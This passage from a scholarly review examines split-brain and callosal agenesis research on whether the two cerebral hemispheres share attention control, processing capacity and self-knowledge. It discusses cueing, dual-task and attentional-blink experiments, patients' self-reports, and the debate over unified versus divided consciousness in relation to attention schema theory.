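People born without a corpus callosum, a condition called agenesis, offer another way to test whether attention needs it. Hines, Paul and Brown (2002), in *Spatial attention in agenesis of the corpus callosum*, tested ten such people and nine matched controls. The people with agenesis had significantly more trouble than the controls shifting attention from a cued location to a target in the opposite hemifield. They had no extra trouble when the target appeared elsewhere in the same hemifield. The results were the same whether the cue was a stimulus off to one side or a symbol in the centre. Hines and colleagues concluded that pathways below the cortex cannot completely unify spatial attention.

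The 1981 tests with P.S. and J.W. required something different, so their results need not contradict this one. P.S. and J.W. had to use a cue on one side to prepare for a digit on the other. An invalid cue indicated the wrong cell but the correct side, so they never had to move their attention back across the midline. People with agenesis did have to, and that was the part they found hard. A brain without a corpus callosum might be good at sending attention to either side when it has time to prepare, but slow to move it back from the wrong side.

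Slow correction alone could occur with either one focus of attention or two. A single focus might move across the midline more slowly when it has to rely on poorer connections, or there might be two foci, in which case the hemisphere that receives the unexpected target has to start attending almost from scratch. Comparisons with split-brain patients are also risky, because a brain that develops without a corpus callosum has a lifetime to organize itself differently. It is striking that correction is still slow despite this.

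### Unequal hemispheres

The hemispheres do not seem to be equal in controlling attention, so one controller and two equal ones are not the only possibilities. On one influential view, the left hemisphere directs attention mainly to the right side of space, while the right hemisphere can direct it to both sides. This would explain why damage to the right hemisphere often makes people ignore things on their left (a condition called neglect), while damage to the left hemisphere has milder effects, since the right hemisphere can still cover both sides.

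Hausmann, Corballis and Fabri (2021), in *Revisiting the attentional bias in the split brain*, tested for a left-right bias in attention in two men with complete callosotomies, D.D.C. and D.D.V. Each trial showed two bars, one above the other, that shaded gradually from black to white. The bars were mirror images, one dark at the left end and the other at the right, so they were equally dark overall. Someone who keeps choosing the bar with its dark end on the right as the darker one is probably attending more to the right side. Each man judged 40 pairs for darkness and then the same 40 for brightness, with his eyes free to move.

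D.D.C.'s choices followed the right side every time in both runs. D.D.V.'s followed it on 38 of 40 pairs in the first run but only 25 of 40 in the second, which was not a significant bias on its own. On a scale where 0 is no bias and 100 is the largest possible bias to the right, D.D.C. scored 100 twice, and D.D.V. scored 90 and then 25. Healthy people of similar ages average about −8 to −11, a slight bias to the left. Stroke patients with damage to the right hemisphere average 83.5. Both men could point to the two ends of the bars, so they were not simply failing to see the left side.

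The men answered aloud, so perhaps the bias reflects only the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere would have answered differently. Hausmann and colleagues think this is unlikely for D.D.V. because in an earlier experiment, *Line Bisection in the Split Brain*, he marked the middle of a line too far to the right with either hand. If using the left hand had given the right hemisphere control of attention, the bias should have disappeared or reversed with that hand. They do not offer the same evidence for D.D.C.

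But D.D.V. may not be typical. In another study he responded to only 1 of 60 flashes on the left with his right hand, and to 13 of 60 with his left. Other split-brain patients detect such flashes without this difficulty, so he seems unusually dependent on his left hemisphere and looks like someone with one dominant controller. Three patients whom Plourde and Sperry tested in 1984 showed no consistent neglect when they had to find the middle of a rod. Two of them tended to err to the left with the left hand and, for some positions of the rod, to the right with the right hand. We would expect this if each hand brought a different hemisphere's attention into play, so these two patients look a little more like people with two controllers.

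The location of the cut may matter too. In the line experiment, two patients with anterior callosotomies had biases much like those of intact people, but a patient who had lost the rear of the corpus callosum marked lines far to the left with either hand. The rear part seems to help balance attention between the sides. If Arguin and colleagues are right, the front part helps to prevent two separate foci, so a person might lose this balance but keep a single focus, or the reverse.

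Holtzman and colleagues had already asked in 1981 whether the separated hemispheres control attention together or whether one of them dominates. Gazzaniga later combined both views in *Spheres of Influence*, a Scientific American article for general readers. He still held that split-brain patients have one integrated system for spatial attention. But he also wrote that each hemisphere orients reflexively on its own, while the two compete to control voluntary orienting and the left usually wins.

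If that is right, a single focus of attention could have two controllers competing to move it. The 1984 test could easily have missed this. Suppose that J.W. took 900 milliseconds after a focused cue, 1,000 after a neutral cue and 1,100 after an invalid one (these numbers are made up). If the left hemisphere had won on every divided trial, his attention would always have gone to the right. He would have taken 900 milliseconds when the digit was on the right and 1,100 when it was on the left. His average would have been 1,000, the same as after a neutral cue.

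Gazzaniga's review gives only one average for the divided trials. Separate averages for digits on the left and right could show whether J.W.'s attention stayed neutral or regularly went to one side. A regular bias would mean that the reported average combined faster responses on one side with slower responses on the other. It would not prove that he had two controllers, because a single biased controller might produce the same pattern. Arguin's result is harder to explain this way, because one focus that always went to the same side could not make responses to both sides as fast, on average, as focused cues do.

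## Dual-task experiments: shared limits on memory and response

Cueing experiments show where a patient's attention goes, but not how much processing capacity each hemisphere has. The hemispheres could share capacity even if they attend to different places, and each could have its own even if the patient has a single focus of attention, as J.W. seemed to. To test whether they share capacity, researchers give a patient two tasks at once, one for each hemisphere.

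In dual-task experiments, researchers make only one of the tasks harder and check whether performance on the other suffers, which is a sign of a shared limit. Gazzaniga compares processing resources to fuel, because whatever goes to one task is not available for the other. If each hemisphere has its own fuel, the right hemisphere should do equally well however hard the left is working.

Interference alone does not show that two tasks draw on a shared capacity, because they may need the same hand, or the person may mix up the items. A good experiment therefore varies how much one hemisphere has to do and keeps everything else as constant as possible.

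### Shapes and words

Jeffrey Holtzman and Gazzaniga published the first of these experiments in 1982. A split-brain patient saw three pairs of shapes, one after another, each for 150 milliseconds, with one shape of each pair on the left and the other on the right. A second after the last pair, a single shape appeared on one side, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it had been among the shapes on that side.

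In the hard condition, each hemisphere saw three different shapes. In the easy condition, one hemisphere saw three different shapes while the other saw one shape three times. A hemisphere with three shapes to remember did better when the other had only one. Each hemisphere saw three flashes in both conditions, so the amount of visual stimulation stayed the same and only the number of shapes to remember changed.

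According to Gazzaniga, the hard condition used the same three shapes on both sides. If the hemispheres had pooled their memories, the patient would have had only three shapes to remember, and the condition should not have been hard. It seems that each hemisphere stored its own copy, and that storing two copies was harder than storing one.

A follow-up tested two patients, J.W. and V.P., with common words. One hemisphere always had a list of 10 words to learn, and the other had a list of 2, 10 or 20. The experimenters showed each hemisphere 20 words in total, so a list of 2 appeared ten times and a list of 10 appeared twice. They then tested each hemisphere separately, mixing words from its list with new ones.

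The hemisphere with 10 words recognised more of them when the other hemisphere had fewer to learn. The effect was significant for J.W. (p < 0.04) and for the two patients combined (p < 0.05), but not for V.P. alone. Response times did not differ between conditions. Gazzaniga wrote that the results "strongly suggest" that the remaining connections let the brain distribute resources between the hemispheres, which is too strong for an effect that depends so much on one patient. However, according to *Splitting of the P3 component during dual-task processing in a patient* (Hesselmann, Naccache and colleagues, 2012), the shapes experiment had tested V.P., so there is some evidence of a shared limit from both patients, with different material.

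Movement experiments also give a hint of shared limits. *The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions* (Franz, 2012) describes an older experiment by Kreuter and colleagues in which a split-brain patient tapped with both index fingers while doing mental tasks aloud. When she had to recite every other letter of the alphabet, her right hand, and sometimes both hands, stopped while she paused to think. During some ordinary conversation, her left hand kept tapping although her right hand did not move. The left hemisphere controls both speech and the right hand, which explains why the right hand stopped. But the left hand should not have stopped if the right hemisphere had its own resources. The evidence is again thin, because another patient did similar tasks with only small disruptions.

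### Two patterns that defeated intact brains

In 1985, Holtzman and Gazzaniga published a result that seems to contradict all this. J.W. and two people with intact brains looked at a three-by-three grid on each side. An X moved through four cells of the left grid while another moved through four cells of the right. After 1.5 seconds, an X moved through four cells on one side only, and the person had to judge whether it followed the same path as before on that side.

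The intact people did better than J.W. when the two original paths were the same, but they were no better than chance when the paths were different. J.W. did equally well in both conditions.

Each of J.W.'s hemispheres had one path of four steps to remember, whether the two paths were the same or different. Neither hemisphere could benefit from the paths being the same, because neither had access to the other's path. The two conditions therefore placed the same demand on any memory the hemispheres shared, so J.W. should do equally well in both even if that memory was limited. The shapes and word experiments, by contrast, changed how much one of the hemispheres had to remember.

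The hemispheres can therefore perceive separately but still share a limit on memory. Each registers its own pattern without mixing it with the other's, but both use the same resources to remember the patterns, and the demand on those resources depends on how much each has to remember. This is roughly the view of Gazzaniga, who thinks resources matter most for memory and other cognitive work, and that simple perception requires few of them. He argues that an intact brain combines the two grids into one large problem, which is easy if the paths match and too hard if they don't.

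He also claims that surgery leaves the total amount of resources unchanged, but the evidence for this is weaker. J.W. and the intact people were given the same two paths, and only J.W. could manage them. The intact people may have failed because the paths interfered with each other, for instance by making it hard to track which step belonged to which side, rather than because they ran out of resources. In that case, we can't infer their total resources from their failure. Comparing totals would require increasing the load on patients and controls until both failed, in a task where the two sides are hard to confuse.

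Gazzaniga says that such superior performance is rare. In most experiments, split-brain patients show less interference between conflicting tasks than other people do, but do not outperform them. He attributes this to the experiments' designs, which often require the hemispheres to take turns responding or both hands to respond together. If he is right, the way patients must respond also limits their performance.

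### Two responses in quick succession

The earliest evidence suggested that the hemispheres could respond independently. In an experiment by Gazzaniga and Sperry that Franz describes, the right hand reported whether a light on the right was red or green while the left hand reported whether a patch on the left was light or dark. People with intact brains took about 40 per cent longer to do both tasks than to do one, while split-brain patients took about as long to do both as to do one.

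Pashler et al. (1994), in *Sequential Operation of Disconnected Cerebral Hemispheres in Split-Brain Patients*, got a very different result when the stimuli came one after the other. A light flashed in one hemifield, then a second light flashed in the other. Four patients, including J.W. and V.P., reported the position of each flash with the hand on the same side, so each hemisphere had its own stimulus and response. All four were slow to make the second response when the flashes were close together in time, much like people with intact brains.

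The usual explanation of this delay is a bottleneck. Perceiving a stimulus and carrying out a movement can overlap with other work, but the brain can choose only one response at a time. Suppose that perception takes 100 milliseconds, choosing a response 200, and moving 100. A single response then takes 400 milliseconds. If a second stimulus appears 100 milliseconds after the first, the brain has perceived it by 200 milliseconds but doesn't finish choosing the first response until 300. The second response has to wait 100 milliseconds, so it comes 500 milliseconds after its stimulus. If the second stimulus appears 200 milliseconds after the first, the second response doesn't have to wait.

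Because the patients showed this delay without a corpus callosum, Pashler et al. concluded that structures below the cortex help to sequence the choice of responses. If so, both hemispheres share a mechanism that controls an important step between seeing and acting.

In 1998, Richard Ivry and colleagues examined J.W. more closely. He was again slow on the second response, but when they changed the rules linking stimuli to responses, his performance differed from that of people with intact brains in ways that a shared stage for choosing responses would not explain. They proposed a later bottleneck, in which each hemisphere could choose its own response but the two could not start their responses independently.

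Drawing experiments support this distinction. In *Dissociation of Spatial and Temporal Coupling in the Bimanual Movements*, people with intact brains distorted their movements when their hands had to follow different paths, and took much longer to plan and make them. Callosotomy patients did neither, but their hands still moved in time with each other, as other people's do. The surgery apparently separated the planning of the two hands' movements but not their timing.

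#### A limit or a strategy?

There may not be a fixed bottleneck. In *Parallel Response Selection after Callosotomy*, Hazeltine, Weinstein and Ivry (2008) presented both stimuli at once and gave neither task priority. People with intact brains were still much slower with two tasks than with one, but most of this slowdown disappeared in the split-brain patients (J.W. and V.P. again). Hazeltine and colleagues suggest that patients in the earlier studies may have held back the second response until they had started the first, because the instructions put one task first. This would also explain why Gazzaniga and Sperry, whose patients did both tasks together, found almost no slowdown.

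Responding in the right order may be especially hard for a split-brain patient, because the hemispheres cannot easily tell which stimulus came first. J.W. could not judge the order of two lights when Gazzaniga's group tested him, although two of three patients in another laboratory seemed able to do so across the midline. A patient who isn't sure of the order may slow down both responses to be safe.

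Hesselmann and colleagues found this pattern in AC, a man who had lost the rear half of his corpus callosum. He saw a digit on one side and then a digit on the other, and used the hand on the same side as each digit to indicate whether it was larger or smaller than 5. When the gap between the digits shrank from 800 to 100 milliseconds, his second response slowed by about half a second and his first by about 200 milliseconds. An ordinary bottleneck should slow only the second response, because the first task does not have to wait. In controls with an intact callosum, the gap hardly affected the first response.

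The researchers also recorded the P3, a brain wave that many researchers link to deciding about a stimulus. In intact people, the P3 to the second digit came 280 milliseconds late when the gap was 100 milliseconds. In AC it was only 12 milliseconds late. When the second digit was on the right, he took about 520 milliseconds longer to respond to it than to a digit shown alone, so nearly all of the delay must have come from something the P3 did not reflect.

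This is good evidence that some work can happen in parallel even when there appears to be a bottleneck. But AC had only a partial cut and some damage to his left parietal lobe. When he did two tasks, a reliable P3 appeared only over his left hemisphere. The recordings therefore suggest that his left hemisphere did not have to wait for his right, but they cannot show whether his right had to wait for his left.

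Even a strategy of waiting requires some coordination, because the hemisphere that holds back has to detect when the other has responded. It might do so through a shared controller or through cross-cueing, such as feeling the other arm move or hearing the key. Hazeltine's result therefore weakens the case for a built-in shared stage, but it doesn't show that the hemispheres work independently.

### Two letters in rapid sequence

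The attentional blink, a tendency to miss a second target for about half a second after the first, can be tested without requiring patients to respond quickly. If each hemisphere had its own capacity for identifying targets, a letter shown to one hemisphere should not make the other miss the next letter.

Giesbrecht and Kingstone (2004), in *Right hemisphere involvement in the attentional blink*, tested J.W. and six controls. Two letters appeared one after the other, in the same hemifield or in opposite ones, and a digit covered each letter as soon as it had been shown. J.W. then used a list to point out the letters he had seen. The researchers counted his answers for the second letter only when he had identified the first.

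J.W. identified the second letter on 55 per cent of trials when the gap was 114 milliseconds, 57 per cent at 298 milliseconds and 73 per cent at 696 milliseconds. The controls improved from 81 to 98 per cent over the same gaps. J.W.'s blink occurred whether the letters went to the same hemisphere or to different ones, so a letter shown to one hemisphere could impair identification of a letter shown to the other.

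However, J.W.'s hemispheres were far from equal. Averaged over the gaps between the letters, he identified 87 per cent of second letters on the right but only 37 per cent on the left, where the gap also mattered more. Letters sent to the left hemisphere could interfere with the right hemisphere, but there was little sign of the reverse. A common supply that both hemispheres used equally should have produced interference both ways.

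Giesbrecht and Kingstone offer two explanations. The left hemisphere may take over resources in the right hemisphere through connections below the cortex. Or the right hemisphere may be busy moving attention to a letter on the right side when the next letter arrives. This is possible if, as many researchers think, the right hemisphere directs attention to both sides of space. The second explanation does not require the right hemisphere to share any resources with the left.

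### What a shared limit can mean

Taken at face value, these data suggest that the hemispheres do not allocate resources fully independently. If each hemisphere had its own supply and used it independently, the length of one word list would not have affected memory for the other list. How strongly this result bears on the number of attention controllers depends on why the hemispheres share a limit.

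The most direct explanation for the shared limits would be that one controller sets how much processing each hemisphere gets. If so, the argument for two subjects fails at its first step, at least for resource allocation. But Gazzaniga warned that resource allocation and spatial attention may not be the same process, so a single controller for one would not imply a single controller for the other.

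Alternatively, the hemispheres might share only their level of arousal, or overall alertness. A demanding task could tire both hemispheres even if each controlled its own attention. Similarly, two computers on one overloaded power supply, or two artificial attention controllers sharing a memory budget, would both slow down without either directing the other or any program managing both.

A shared response stage would require even less unity. Gazzaniga's group showed J.W. and V.P. two letters and asked them to give one response if there was a vowel and another if there were only consonants. With one letter on each side, they took 0.8 to 1.2 seconds if at least one was a vowel, but 1.5 to 1.7 seconds if neither was. Gazzaniga's explanation is that each hemisphere was ready to answer "yes" if it saw a vowel, and "no" was the default if neither had done so after a while. The patients could thus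 give one answer about both letters without comparing them or having a common controller.

Finally, the hemispheres may compete for control of the body. A person has one mouth and one direction of gaze, so two controllers would often interfere with each other. Reuter-Lorenz, Nozawa and colleagues (1995), in *Fate of neglected targets*, found that J.W. could say when a target had appeared on the left, but his accuracy fell by 34 per cent when there were targets on both sides. Perhaps the left hemisphere's response to its own target got access to speech first. A shared limit caused by such competition would not be evidence for a single controller, because competition requires at least two.

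Of these possibilities, only a single controller bears directly on how many attention controllers a patient has. The word-list results make the last two less likely as a complete explanation, because patients only had to watch while learning, and experimenters later tested one hemisphere at a time. But the results don't distinguish a single controller from common arousal, or from two controllers that draw on the same supply. Researchers could offer a reward for remembering the words on one side and see whether memory for the other side suffered. If it didn't, a single controller that moves resources to where they matter most would seem less likely. If it did, the question would still be open, because two controllers could produce the same trade-off if one took more of the supply.

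## Patients' reports and each hemisphere's knowledge of itself

If people call themselves aware because of what an attention schema contains, then patients' reports about themselves are more direct evidence of a schema than how fast they search or follow a cue. But the right hemisphere usually cannot speak, so experimenters have had to question it in other ways.

### Questions for the right hemisphere

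In 1977, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga questioned P.S., who later took part in the first cueing experiment. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) describe the tests in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*. The experimenters presented questions to his right hemisphere alone, and he spelled his answers with Scrabble tiles. He spelled PAUL when asked who he was, and LIZ, his girlfriend's name, when asked about his favourite girl. He gave his mood as GOOD, and later as SILLY. When asked what job he wanted, he spelled AUTOMOBILE RACE, although he routinely said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman.

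P.S. also rated words shown to one hemisphere at a time. In one test he pointed to a number from 1 (good) to 7 (bad). For six of the twelve words, the two hemispheres' ratings were at least four points apart, and the right hemisphere's rating was almost always worse. It gave "nice", "mother", "sex" and his own name a 6 or a 7, while the left hemisphere gave each a 1. In another test he chose from five options between "like very much" and "dislike very much". The hemispheres agreed on 12 of 16 words, and both rated "Paul" as "like very much".

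Marinsek and Gazzaniga conclude that each hemisphere has its own opinions, which sometimes match and sometimes don't. But the same hemisphere rated "Paul" as bad on one scale and liked it very much on the other, so the ratings may instead reflect trouble with a numbered scale whose high end meant "bad". It cannot simply have read the scale backwards, because it rated "car" and "money" as good. The disagreement about jobs doesn't depend on a scale, but the evidence for it is a single answer.

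Sperry, Zaidel and Zaidel ran a similar test in 1979 with another patient, L.B., who rated pictures with his thumb. When the pictures went to his right hemisphere, he gave a thumbs-down to Hitler, Castro and a war scene, a thumbs-up to Churchill and scenes from ballet, and a level thumb to Nixon. These ratings matched what he said aloud when the pictures went to his left hemisphere. The match shows that the right hemisphere's answers were sensible, but it is no evidence of a separate point of view. Two hemispheres that had shared one life would probably give matching ratings, and so would a single person asked twice.

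Marinsek and Gazzaniga caution that L.B.'s right hemisphere may have had many bad associations with Hitler's face, and that a thumbs-down may have been a conditioned response to them, which would not have required him to examine his feelings. They think P.S.'s Scrabble answers were more than conditioned responses, because a person can arrange the tiles in any number of ways. This is less convincing for his name, since people write their own names so often that spelling one may take no self-examination. The change from GOOD to SILLY is better evidence, since a fixed association should have produced the same word twice, though nobody could check that his mood had changed. P.S. also had some language in both hemispheres, so other patients' right hemispheres may not be able to do as much.

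Face recognition in other patients gives some support. According to de Haan and colleagues, either hemisphere of a split-brain patient can recognise a photograph as a picture of the patient. A disconnected right hemisphere therefore seems to have at least some information about who the person is and, in P.S.'s case, about how he felt. Under attention schema theory, however, a model of the self is not enough without a model of attention.

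### Can each hemisphere hold an illusion?

Marinsek and Gazzaniga collected this evidence to find out whether illusionism, the family of views that includes attention schema theory, could be true of split-brain patients. They discuss the philosopher Keith Frankish's version. He thinks experiences seem to have special felt qualities because introspection gives people a simplified and distorted picture of their own sensory states. Marinsek and Gazzaniga believe that both hemispheres stay conscious after the operation. If they and Frankish are right, each hemisphere must be able to introspect and to fall for an illusion.

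They rely on patients P.S. and L.B. for evidence of introspection. Their evidence of illusions comes from experiments in which each hemisphere saw motion where nothing moved and outlines where none were drawn. They conclude only that illusionism could, in theory, explain consciousness in both hemispheres. The evidence supports that conclusion but not much more, because an illusory outline is a mistake about the world, whereas the illusion Frankish has in mind is a mistake about oneself. A simple vision program could mistakenly detect an outline without having any information about itself.

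Marinsek and Gazzaniga also say that illusionists need to propose how the brain produces the illusion before anyone can properly test the idea on split-brain patients. Attention schema theory proposes a mechanism, so researchers testing it would look for a model of attention in each hemisphere. Marinsek and Gazzaniga come closest to this when they claim that the right hemisphere can control attention voluntarily, citing the 1981 cueing experiment. But in that experiment a cue on either side could direct attention to the other, so it cannot show that the right hemisphere was directing attention by itself.

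### The interpreter

All the illusions about the self that Marinsek and Gazzaniga describe come from the left hemisphere. In one demonstration, experimenters showed a patient's right hemisphere a command to stand. He stood, and when they asked why, he said he was thirsty and wanted to get a drink. In another, experimenters showed the word "smile" to the right hemisphere and "face" to the left. The patient drew a smiling face, and when asked why, he said that nobody wants a sad face around.

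Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter", a system in the left hemisphere that produces causal explanations for whatever the person does. It has no access to the command that went to the right hemisphere, so it bases its explanation on what it does have access to, such as the fact that the patient is now standing. The answers are often plausible enough that a listener who didn't know about the command would have no reason to doubt them. Gazzaniga thinks the interpreter works the same way in people with intact brains, where it is harder to detect because it usually has access to the true cause too.

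Bekir and colleagues saw something similar in their patient TJ. She had to copy patterns with coloured blocks, a task that usually depends on the right hemisphere. She could not even arrange four blocks in a square with her right hand, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then copied five of six patterns correctly with her left hand. The researchers call this an anecdote, and they stopped testing her right hand after two attempts. But it suggests that the interpreter can also explain failures by inventing a fault in the patient's own perception.

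The interpreter may also explain why patients feel unified. During the picture ratings, L.B. gave three thumbs-down in a row. When the experimenter questioned the third, L.B. said, "Guess I'm antisocial." He treated the ratings as his own, although his left hemisphere had not seen the pictures. Patients seem to feel unified even when their hands conflict. In a 1940 report, one of the first split-brain patients described opening a door with her right hand while her left pushed to close it. She blamed poor coordination in the muscles of her left side and did not suggest that anyone else was moving them.

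The frequency of such conflicts is uncertain. Corballis (2010), in *Visions of the Split Brain*, calls the stories extremely rare and possibly apocryphal. One of his patients had passed a driving test and regularly drove on New Hampshire highways. In daily life, eye and head movements give both hemispheres much the same view, so patients have few occasions to notice that anything is missing.

A patient's claim to feel like one person is weak evidence that there is only one subject, because if the speaking hemisphere has no information about a second subject, it will not report one. Under attention schema theory, the feeling of unity may also be just part of what a schema represents. Spoken reports also leave out the right hemisphere. P.S. spelled the same name with the Scrabble tiles that he gave aloud, but nobody in that experiment asked whether he felt alone.

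### Reports from the whole visual field

The interpreter has something to explain only if the speaking hemisphere lacks the information that caused the action. On the classic account, it does lack that information, and which side of the visual field a patient can report on depends on how he responds. Earlier researchers had mostly described this pattern without measuring it, according to *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press, 2017). They could not say whether what a patient could report depended entirely or just largely on which hand he used, and only complete dependence would suggest two completely independent agents.

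Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two men with complete callosotomies, D.D.C. and D.D.V. The men had to detect, locate, name and compare stimuli, and match their orientation. The stimuli included dots, simple shapes, tilted rectangles and pictures of objects. The men answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in speech, while an eye tracker checked that they were looking at the centre.

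Both men could report stimuli anywhere in the visual field, however they answered. This was also true when they were highly confident, so they were probably not making lucky guesses about things they had not consciously seen. But they could not tell whether two stimuli on opposite sides were the same. De Haan and colleagues describe one patient who was better at matching pictures on the left and much better at matching words to pictures on the right, whether he answered with either hand or by speaking. The researchers concluded in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* that each patient was one agent with divided perception.

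This result is surprising because D.D.V. missed many flashes on his left in another study. His ability to report what is there must depend heavily on the task or circumstances.

#### Three ways to share an answer

In *Unifying control over the body* (2018), Volz, Hillyard and colleagues argue that two separate streams of consciousness could have produced the same reports. They offer three explanations, which could all be true at once.

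Both camps accept that subcortical pathways could carry rough information about where a stimulus is, and independent evidence supports this. Corballis describes patients who can tell whether two sloping lines on opposite sides would meet, and who see a dot jump from one side to the other when two dots flash in succession. This explanation doesn't favour either camp, because a pathway inside the brain could join one agent's perceptions or let two agents share them.

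If a hemisphere can control the hand on its own side, the hemisphere that saw a stimulus could point to it with either hand. J.W.'s drawings suggest such control. When "arrow" went to one hemisphere and "bow" to the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, which seemed to combine the two words. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", it drew a fire and then a dog on top. One hemisphere had apparently drawn its own word with the hand that the other mainly controls. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, reply that there is very little evidence that a hemisphere can guide the precise movements needed for pointing on its own side. Volz and colleagues think it can easily manage simple pointing. Same-side control cannot explain accurate speech about things on the left.

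Cross-cueing could account for speech, since the left hemisphere might learn what the right has seen from a movement of the eyes or face too small for an observer to notice. Joe, the patient who drew the cowboy hat, did something like this openly. An experimenter flashed a digit on his left, and he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the correct number. De Haan and colleagues note that this looks like two agents talking to each other, but might also be one person who knows the answer and needs help saying it.

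Pinto and colleagues make three points against cross-cueing. Patients have no reason to develop it, because in ordinary life they can move their eyes. It can probably carry only about one bit, enough to choose between two options, and most of the 2017 tasks needed more. The Amsterdam group also noted, in a letter that Volz and colleagues discuss, that the men located stimuli about equally fast with either hand, although passing a cue should take time.

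L.B. is a counterexample to the first two points. In 1971 he could name any of the eight numbers from 2 to 9 when it appeared on his left, so about three bits of information had to reach speech. His response time increased linearly with the size of the number, and he explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". He had plainly found a strategy, though the experimenters could not tell whether the signal travelled through his muscles or inside his brain. His slow responses would also have revealed the strategy. Volz and colleagues complain that the 2017 study did not report response times for spoken answers, where they would be most useful.

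Volz and colleagues also predicted that cross-cueing would convey location more easily than identity, and they say the 2017 study found this. But according to the study's own abstract, patients also recognised identity well above chance, however they responded. The disagreement may partly be about degree, since patients named pictures on the right much better. Even so, if patients can identify pictures on the left aloud with any reliability, small eye movements don't easily explain it.

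The positive case for two streams of consciousness is that the right hemisphere can match pictures to words, hold them in memory and start suitable actions without the speaking hemisphere knowing. Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that it could do all this without being conscious. People who think the intact brain does a great deal unconsciously may not share this intuition. These abilities also provide little evidence about attention schemas, because a hemisphere could have them all without any model of its attention.

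### Confident about a comparison he could not make

The 2023 study tested D.D.C. again, this time on how well he knew his own abilities. Two shapes appeared for 120 milliseconds, and he said whether they were the same and how confident he was, from 1 (guessing) to 3 (certain). When both shapes were on one side, he did better than chance and was more accurate when he felt more confident. When they were on opposite sides, he did no better than chance, and his confidence was unrelated to his accuracy. Yet he gave the top rating on 52 per cent of these trials, compared with 21 per cent when the shapes were on the same side. He also said that the trials with one shape on each side were much easier.

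The layout of the display probably explains part of this. Shapes on opposite sides were each 7 degrees from the centre, while two shapes on the same side were at 7 and 21 degrees, and the outer one would have been hard to see. People with intact brains also find the central pair easier. D.D.C.'s confidence seems to have reflected how clearly he saw the shapes rather than whether he had managed to compare them. He had some knowledge of his own perception, but it did not include the missing connection between his hemispheres.

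Pinto and colleagues suggest that an intact brain joins the two halves of the visual field automatically, and that D.D.C. still expects this to happen. They admit that the surgery might instead have damaged his insight into his own abilities. Someone who believes in two subjects could say that the left hemisphere saw one clear shape, assumed a second, and gave all the answers. Asking him what the shapes were, or collecting a separate confidence rating with each hand, would have helped.

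In a second experiment, D.D.C. had to combine information from two stimuli shown one after the other. A square or a circle appeared on one side, and after a pause a question mark or an X appeared on the same side or the other. He had to choose "X" if he saw an X, and the earlier shape if he saw a question mark. He was correct on 80.8 per cent of trials when the two stimuli were on opposite sides and 74.2 per cent when they were on the same side. On trials with a question mark, the only ones that required him to remember the shape, the figures were 68.7 and 58.7 per cent respectively.

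Pinto and colleagues describe his memory for the shapes as almost perfect, but these scores do not support that description. They report that both of the lower scores were far better than chance, but they apparently calculated chance as if he were choosing among three options. Someone who had recognised the question mark would know that the answer was a square or a circle, and would guess correctly half the time. There were at most 48 such trials in each condition, so luck alone would typically move the score about 7 points away from 50. Luck could plausibly explain the score of 58.7, but it is an unlikely explanation for the 68.7.

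Some information therefore crossed the midline, although D.D.C. could not compare the same shapes when they appeared together. Pinto and colleagues propose that the surgery cut a fast, automatic route and spared a slow, deliberate one, which might carry an abstract idea such as "circle" instead of a detailed image. They doubt that cross-cueing explains this, since one hemisphere would have had to get the answer from the other on half the trials, and D.D.C. would surely have noticed.

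However, the task required very little information to pass between the hemispheres. If only the left hemisphere could speak, and the shape was on the left and the question mark on the right, it needed to learn whether the shape was a square or a circle. If the positions were reversed, it needed to learn whether the second symbol was a question mark or an X. Either way, it needed one bit, about as much as Pinto and colleagues think cross-cueing can carry. Using six shapes instead of two would make the experiment a much better test of their idea.

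### New patients, and a centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues found no sign of unified control in three patients with complete callosotomies, and they present this as evidence against the Amsterdam group's view. They suggest that D.D.C. and D.D.V. may have relied on cross-cueing.

Their bedside tests are a weak basis for this conclusion. One of the three patients, NR, named three of five objects in his left hand. The researchers count this as chance, but guessing would do that well only about 6 per cent of the time. He also made hand gestures on spoken command almost as well with the left hand as with the right.

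Michael Miller, who led that research, described a better comparison at a meeting in March 2026. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), he says that some of the new patients did a computerised version of the 2017 task with eye tracking and again showed no unified control. De Haan defended the opposite view at the same session. The abstract gives no numbers and has not been peer reviewed. If the result holds up, the choice of task cannot explain why the two groups disagree, and the remaining explanations are differences between the patients or in the time since their operations.

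Time since surgery is a plausible explanation. Bekir's three patients were between 6 and 34 months past surgery, whereas D.D.C. and D.D.V. had lived with a split brain for far longer. According to Discover, the Amsterdam group acknowledged that patients might develop ways to reintegrate information over the years. Someone could test this by giving the new patients the same task every few years. If they slowly became able to name what was on their left, that would show the ability is learned, though it could come from better cueing or from new use of the remaining pathways.

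According to UC Santa Barbara, BT's surgeon meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped when an artery became dangerously congested, leaving a centimetre of splenium. Scans of BT's brain are consistent with his normal behaviour. In the study *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), activity in his two hemispheres was coordinated much as in an intact brain, while patients with complete cuts showed what CRC 1451 (2025), a research centre in Cologne, calls extensive disruption. The amount of information that reaches speech is evidently not proportional to the number of fibres.

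Scans cannot settle whether the hemispheres share a model of the self. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* discusses a patient whose default mode network, a set of areas that many researchers link to thinking about oneself, was still active on both sides four decades after surgery. This activity does not establish a shared self-model. A poster at the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports that some sensory and movement networks also looked connected in patients who failed the behavioural tests. The researchers had patients watch a film to find out whether the same input to both hemispheres could make them appear connected, since two people watching the same film might also show matching activity.

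### The missing test

Neither hemisphere was asked about its attention in any of these studies. P.S. reported his name and mood, D.D.C. reported his confidence, and the other patients reported what they had seen or felt. The missing experiment would have each hemisphere report where its attention is, while a separate measure shows where it actually is.

An experiment might mark four positions in each hemifield and have the patient learn to attend to one on each side. On some trials a target would appear, and the response time would show which positions had the patient's attention. On others the display would disappear, and the patient would use each hand to point to the position on the same side that had been holding attention.

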